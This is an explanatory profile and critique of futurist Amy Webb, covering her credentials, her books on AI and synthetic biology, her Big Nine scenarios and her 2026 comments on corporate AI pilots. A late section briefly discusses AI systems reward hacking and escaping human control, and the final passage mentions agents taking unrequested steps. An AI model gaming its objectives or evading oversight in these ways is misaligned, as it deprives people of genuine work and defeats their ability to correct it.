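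Victor was delighted with the course and said she had begun, without trying, to notice contradictions and inflections, two items on Webb's CIPHER checklist. Her account gives a good sense of how the teaching feels, but NYU chose Victor to promote the programme. She doesn't say whether a4 changed any decision because of the scenarios, which is the test Webb would apply.

FTSG shortens "adjunct professor" to "professor", and Elevate went further by calling her "a professor of strategic foresight". The difference is one of rank and doesn't make her teaching less serious, since NYU lets her run a course she designed.

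### Official titles and unnamed administrations

Webb's best-described government role was as a delegate to the US-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev created it in 2009 so their governments could work together on subjects from nuclear security to culture. According to her NYU faculty profile, Webb advised on the future of technology and international diplomacy, and Elevate's biography says she also advised on media. Neither mentions a meeting she attended or a proposal she made. The Online News Association's 2014 biography listed the post as current, although the United States had suspended the commission's work that spring over Russia's annexation of Crimea.

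Webb's NYU and FTSG biographies list two other posts without describing what she has done in them. She is a foresight fellow at the Center for Strategic Foresight in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The centre looks for long-term trends that might cause trouble for the government, and its fellows are outside experts. She is also a visiting fellow at Oxford's Saïd Business School, a post she already held in 2019. Neither biography mentions the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, so any role she had there has probably ended.

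Her positions at the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, are harder to count because two NYU sources list them differently. Her NYU profile lists her as a member of a foresight advisory board and a global risks board, and as a partner in the AI Governance Alliance, which brings companies and governments together on rules for AI. NYU Stern's *Only At Stern* lists a foresight council, a risk advisory council, a "Global Futures Council" and the same alliance. Some of these are probably the same body under two names. Such boards can usually give advice but not make policy.

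*Only At Stern* also lists the board of South by Southwest among her policy roles, which is an odd category for it. The seat matters because Webb helps oversee the festival where her firm launches its annual report to its biggest audience. She had a similar double role at the Online News Association, where she sat on the board from 2009 to 2012 while giving her yearly talk.

The largest claim is that Webb has advised three White House administrations, but FTSG doesn't name the presidents, the officials or the years. The Online News Association's 2018 biography was vaguer, saying she had advised "White House leadership" and three-star generals on the future of AI. The Milken Institute, an economic think tank, repeats the claim in an event biography, but it says that speakers write their own biographies and that it does not check them, so this doesn't confirm the claim. The advising could have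 been years of regular work or one briefing under each president. White House visitor logs, which the Obama and Biden administrations published, would be a sensible place to start checking.

### Hollywood and the management rankings

FTSG says Webb advises writers, directors and producers on projects for Netflix, Hulu and Marvel. It doesn't name a film or series, so we can't tell what she contributed. The firm treats this as a regular line of business and has a contact for producers working on stories about technology or the future.

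By 2014 Webb was an Emmy judge and a member of the Academy of Television Arts & Sciences, which awards the prime-time Emmys. FTSG now describes her as a voting member of the *National* Academy of Television Arts & Sciences, a separate organisation that covers news and other categories. She may have belonged to both, or one of her biographies may have the name wrong.

Her most prominent honour is her place in the Thinkers50, a ranking of management thinkers published every two years. She won its Radar Award for rising thinkers in 2017, joined the main list in 2021 and came fourth in 2023. FTSG now lists her as third, presumably in the 2025 edition. NYU Stern's *Adjunct Professor Amy Webb is highlighted* (2025) reports that Poets&Quants, a news site about business schools, also put her in its top three professors that November. The site probably drew on the Thinkers50, so its ranking may not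 be independent.

Two business journalists, Stuart Crainer and Des Dearlove, started the Thinkers50 ranking in 2001. It has traditionally combined public votes with the views of a panel of advisers, and past criteria have included the loyalty of a thinker's followers as well as the rigour of the research. A high place is good evidence that Webb is influential among managers, but much weaker evidence that her forecasts are accurate, because a thinker can rank highly without anyone checking their forecasts.

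## What do her books argue, and what does she say about AI?

Webb's first book, *Data, A Love Story* (2013), is about online dating and reached an audience well beyond journalism and business. In it, she describes how a run of bad dates led her to treat the dating site JDate as a research problem. She listed 72 things she wanted in a partner, weighted them, and set a minimum score a man had to reach before she would meet him. Then she created ten fake male profiles to study the women who did best on the site. These women wrote short profiles, about 97 words on average, in cheerful and rather general language. Webb, who had pasted parts of her résumé into her own profile, rewrote it to match theirs, became far more popular, and met her husband.

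The study was small, and the women did not know that the men were invented. It could show which profiles attracted attention, but Webb could only guess at how the site's software ranked them. Still, the story was engaging, and her TED talk about the book reached an audience few of whom would ever have opened a trends report. According to a biography in CXOTalk's *Emerging Technologies 2019*, an interview for business executives, the talk had passed six million views and been translated into 32 languages, and a feature film was in production.

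### Nine companies and whom they answer to

Webb explained her forecasting method in *The Signals Are Talking*, then turned to AI in *The Big Nine* (2019), which is about the nine companies she thought controlled its future. She calls the six American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple) the G-MAFIA and the three Chinese ones (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent) the BAT.

She told the political scientist Ian Bremmer in GZERO Media's interview *Big Brother is Watching You* that she chose these firms because they had most of the patents, the best researchers and university partnerships, and their own chips and software frameworks. She left out Huawei because it made components that fitted into the wider system. She also left out Nvidia, although most of the AI industry was already training its models on Nvidia's chips.

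Webb calls the people running these companies altruistic and describes the nine as "our best hope for the future". Her complaint is that the American six have a duty to shareholders who expect something new every year, so the firms announce products at their annual conferences as if breakthroughs came on schedule. She told MPR News (2019) that the American economy rewards competition over collaboration, and that "speed is prioritized over safety" as a result. She also blamed the federal government, which paid for little basic AI research outside the military and so left scientists dependent on the same six companies.

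The three Chinese companies answer to the state, which requires them to share data with it and plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. Webb admires the planning but fears its purpose, which she believes is to surveil people in China and export the same systems to authoritarian governments abroad. She argues that neither group of companies is building AI for the public's long-term interest, because the American companies can't think far ahead and the Chinese companies do so on behalf of the Communist Party.

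CXOTalk's host suggested that Webb's main worry was the concentration of money and talent in a few secretive firms. Webb disagreed, saying the core issue was the lack of long-term planning. This diagnosis suits her business, since she sells long-term planning. It is also lenient on the firms, because it implies they need patient investors rather than the regulators or competition lawyers that an abuse of power might require.

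Most of the harms in the book are small ones that add up, which Webb calls "paper cuts". One of her examples is hiring software that rejects computer science graduates who also studied theology or music, because those courses look like anomalies. She would rather hire those graduates, but no human ever reads their applications. Another is an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll. People click on the pictures they see, the software learns from the clicks, and the next person sees similar ones. Webb partly blames the narrow group of people who build AI, many of whom attended the same universities and studied little ethics or anthropology there.

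### Three futures

The second half of the book follows three scenarios to 2069. All of them involve a single file of a person's purchases, movements, health, schooling and legal history. Webb calls this a personal data record, and much of what happens in the scenarios depends on who controls it.

In the optimistic scenario, people own their records and can withdraw a company's access. The United States adopts a national strategy, and the companies make their systems work together. According to VentureBeat's review (2019), the story starts in 2023, when technology companies and democratic governments declare AI a public good. (In the real 2023, governments held an AI summit at Bletchley Park and several companies made voluntary promises to the White House.) AI later helps cure the common cold and resettle people displaced by climate change. China's economy falters, and the country gives up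 its authoritarian programme to join the alliance.

In the pragmatic scenario, the middle case, everybody admits the problems but makes only minor changes. Each company locks customers' records into its own system, so a person may struggle to get health care or book travel outside it. China extends its control over southern Africa and much of Asia, then exploits badly protected American devices to conquer the United States digitally.

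In the catastrophic scenario, American companies score their customers, creating a digital caste system, and Amazon owns low-income housing. ProSPER, a science-policy group at Washington University in St. Louis, summarises how the scenario ends. Americans come to depend on tiny injected robots that lengthen their lives. The world grows overcrowded and short of resources, and China builds an AI that uses flaws in the robots to kill the populations of America and its allies.

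Webb told CXOTalk that she was having a hard time building a model that did not end badly or catastrophically. But the last scenario depends on five things happening: the robots work, nearly everyone has them, China becomes dominant, its engineers build a superintelligence, and its leaders choose genocide. Even if each step had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 3 per cent. Her scenario about Uber and farming had the same weakness.

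Her more practical idea for the data record was to pay people a fraction of a penny each time a company used their data. She suggested this to Bremmer as a different approach to universal basic income for workers who lose their jobs to automation. The sums don't look promising, since a thousand payments a day at a tenth of a cent each would come to $365 a year.

### The alliance

Webb's main remedy is a Global Alliance on Intelligence Augmentation, or GAIA. Countries and the big technology companies would join, and China would be invited. According to TechTalks' *The future of AI depends on 9 companies* (2020), its staff would include AI researchers, sociologists, economists, game theorists, futurists and political scientists from a wide range of backgrounds. They would write common technical standards, correct bias in widely used datasets, and anticipate what might go wrong as the technology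 advanced.

Webb has given different answers about enforcement. In March 2019, Axios' *The companies that broke AI may be the ones to fix it* reported that she wanted a body with enforcement power, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. About a month later, she told CXOTalk that the body would not function as a regulator. She also called national AI regulation "a terrible idea" because any rule specific enough to matter would soon be out of date. She told Axios that breaking up the companies was impractical.

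That leaves economic pressure. American companies would join to avoid heavier regulation, and China would join if its economy still benefited overall. If China refused, the other members would use their combined economic weight to bargain with it. This could work on a country that needed their markets, but only if the members were willing to lose trade themselves. The nuclear comparison does not support her case much, because the atomic agency can inspect a country and report it, but punishment is up to the UN Security Council, where both China and the United States have a veto.

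Her smaller proposals are easier to carry out. She suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress, and wrote 15 questions to help companies draft a statement of ethics. In a 2019 talk described by Columbia Business School, she asked investors to put less pressure on developers.

### What reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly found the book clear and enjoyable. The Financial Times praised its "clear, jargon-free view" of AI and compared it to a thriller with a bleak ending, according to an extract in NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb's book, "The Big Nine," is reviewed* (2019). VentureBeat's reviewer thought imagining such scenarios was healthy, even if a merged Apple and Amazon system called "Applezon" seemed unlikely. The reviewer also thought parts of the worst case read like science fiction.

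VentureBeat's more serious complaint was that three of the nine companies, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, hardly figure in the scenarios, where the Chinese government does nearly everything. Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence* called the forecasts "unsettlingly plausible" but found the advice to ordinary readers perfunctory, since it included steps such as reading the companies' terms of service.

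ProSPER's members were the harshest critics. They agreed that AI was not on course to help everyone, but thought Webb had reduced its future to a cold war and was too forgiving of American companies. They pointed out that even in her optimistic scenario, nearly everybody hands over a complete personal record to a few firms, which is not so different from the Chinese system she condemns. She calls for diversity, yet the United States, Canada, Japan and the countries of Western Europe lead her alliance. The scenario also raises the possibility of American universities banning Chinese students to put pressure on Beijing.

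These criticisms are largely fair. Webb conceded part of the first one to Bremmer, agreeing that what was happening to poorer Americans was very similar to social credit in China and "just not as codified". But her picture of China was also too simple. In 2019 the country had court blacklists of debtors, a patchwork of local pilot programs and a commercial score called Sesame Credit, but no single score that governed every citizen's life.

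### The nine in late 2026

The rivalry between the United States and China has grown much as Webb expected. Brookings, a Washington research institute, found a widening divide between the two countries in its review of the summer's AI summits. Goldin (2026) reports in *AI Briefing* that a new intergovernmental body on AI formed in Shanghai in July with no Western signatories. Webb had imagined that democracies would form an alliance and China would have to decide whether to join, but she did not foresee a rival body that excluded the West.

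Her list of companies has aged less well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and only Google is among her nine. Brookings named six companies at France's June lunch for AI executives and G7 leaders, and two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta (formerly Facebook), were among Webb's nine. IBM is no longer a leading developer, and Apple has turned to Google's models to improve Siri. In China, Alibaba is still a major developer, but DeepSeek, which surprised the industry in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund rather than one of Webb's nine.

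Webb's defenders can reply that the newcomers depend on the companies she listed. Microsoft began funding OpenAI in 2019, a few months after the book came out, and has since joined Amazon and Google in backing Anthropic and supplying it with computing power. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024) argues that large technology firms use such investments to get early access to a start-up's work and steer its research. Myers West says in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a few firms control the cloud systems, data and labour needed to build AI on a large scale.

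The reply is persuasive about computing. Webb had predicted that within a decade start-ups would have to "pledge our allegiance" to a few American systems, and a company that trains its models in Amazon's data centres has done something close to that. The reply is less persuasive about who makes the decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only just beforehand. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and his staff, which helped to get him reinstated within days. A big investor could influence the outcome but had been unable to prevent the crisis. Three of the nine back Anthropic, and they compete with each other and with it, so none can easily dictate to it.

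The newcomers also fit poorly with her explanation of the race. She blamed Wall Street's demands on listed companies, but OpenAI was privately held and controlled by a non-profit when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and the listed firms rushed to catch up. Competition for customers, talent and prestige was enough to drive the race, and longer deadlines from shareholders, which she recommended, would not have prevented it.

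### How much does she worry about losing control?

Loss of control usually means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. Webb touches on this in several places. In the optimistic scenario, the alliance limits how quickly AI can improve itself once it approaches human intelligence. The pragmatic scenario includes reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the job properly. AI and Faith's *The Big Nine* quotes her as saying that AI "should be boxed in" until researchers know that the benefits outweigh the possible harm or have a way to reduce the risks.

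AI escaping human control is still a minor theme for Webb. In her worst case, China builds a superintelligence to exterminate its enemies, and it obeys. Her main fears are corporate power, Chinese power and poor planning, and she told CXOTalk that she was not talking about killer robots. Her remedies, including a slower pace and a national strategy, follow from those fears. A slower pace would give safety researchers welcome time, but with a national strategy in place, engineers would still need a way to check whether a system cleverer than its makers shares their aims.

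### Biology and "living intelligence"

In 2019 Webb was already complaining that the United States had no strategy for gene editing either. She took up the subject in *The Genesis Machine* (2022), written with the geneticist Andrew Hessel. The book is about synthetic biology, in which scientists design genetic material on a computer, have a machine make it, and put it into a cell, which follows the new instructions. Genentech used a forerunner of this technique in 1978, when it produced insulin by putting a human gene into bacteria. Before that, diabetics relied on insulin from pigs and cattle.

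Webb and Hessel expect the same approach to change food, medicine and human reproduction, and they again use scenarios to explore who would benefit and what could go wrong. The danger is easier to demonstrate than the one in *The Big Nine*, because in 2002 scientists in New York built a working poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. A small group with the right skills could do great harm this way without the resources of a technology company or a government.

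By 2025 Webb had combined her two subjects, AI and biotechnology. With her collaborator Sam Jordan, she argued that they were merging with advanced sensors into "living intelligence", meaning systems that can sense, learn, adapt and evolve. She later called this kind of merging a convergence. One of their examples was DishBrain, a layer of human and mouse brain cells that the Australian company Cortical Labs taught to play the video game *Pong*. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The cells received a regular signal when they hit the ball and a burst of noise when they missed, and their play improved. The other example was AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind system that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target.

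DishBrain and AlphaProteo are both impressive, but neither combines all three technologies. In DishBrain, the cells did the learning, so it didn't need an AI model. AlphaProteo uses AI to design biological molecules, but it doesn't sense its surroundings or evolve. The examples show that the fields are borrowing from each other, but not that they are merging.

### Endless pilots

Webb's latest statements on AI are about the companies that buy it. In an August interview with Fortune, *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, 2026), she said executives were stuck in "pilot purgatory", running one trial after another without changing how the company worked. One client had started 14 or 15 trials since January, and none had grown into anything larger. The teams often left out the legal and IT departments, so each new trial began from nothing.

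She also said that AI has cut the time it takes to make a presentation from a week to a day, but that managers now receive five times as many. On those figures, staff save no time and managers have more to read. Webb said she asks nearly every chief executive what they would do if AI freed a tenth of the company's capacity tomorrow, and that she had yet to get an answer.

Fortune supported her view with a Bain survey of 951 companies. Nearly 40 per cent of those that had measured their savings from AI saved less than 10 per cent, short of the 11 to 20 per cent they had aimed for. The other 60 per cent or so saved at least 10 per cent, so the survey shows disappointment more than failure. Webb expected a reckoning as early as 2027, beginning with missed targets. She has a financial interest, since she sells strategy to these companies, and she said her business had never been better.

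She was blunter at a Fortune conference on 1 October. In *Top futurist Amy Webb sees Fortune 500 firms suffering from 'learned helplessness'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports her saying that large companies were late to AI and were putting huge sums into pilots "with no strategy ahead of them". Some paid outsiders to build technology they would later depend on, and then got stuck. She had given the same warning in 2019, telling executives not to let vendors make their AI decisions for them.

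Another speaker, Michelle Kwon, chief operating officer of the AI video company Runway, offered a somewhat different model. She said Runway's staff had built about 215 internal apps since earlier in the year. One employee had made its newest product, an advertising agent, in a few weeks. Webb admired Runway for its clear vision, but much of this work came from letting people try things without waiting for a plan. That is easier in a young company whose whole staff writes code than in an insurer with 50,000 employees.

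An audience member asked who is liable when an AI agent breaks a contract or causes other harm. Webb replied with a story about a program of her own that had a loop in it and spammed 1,000 people, and she treated such failures as ordinary human ones. That view fits her program, which did exactly what she had programmed it to do, better than it fits an agent, which chooses many of its own steps and may take one that nobody asked for.
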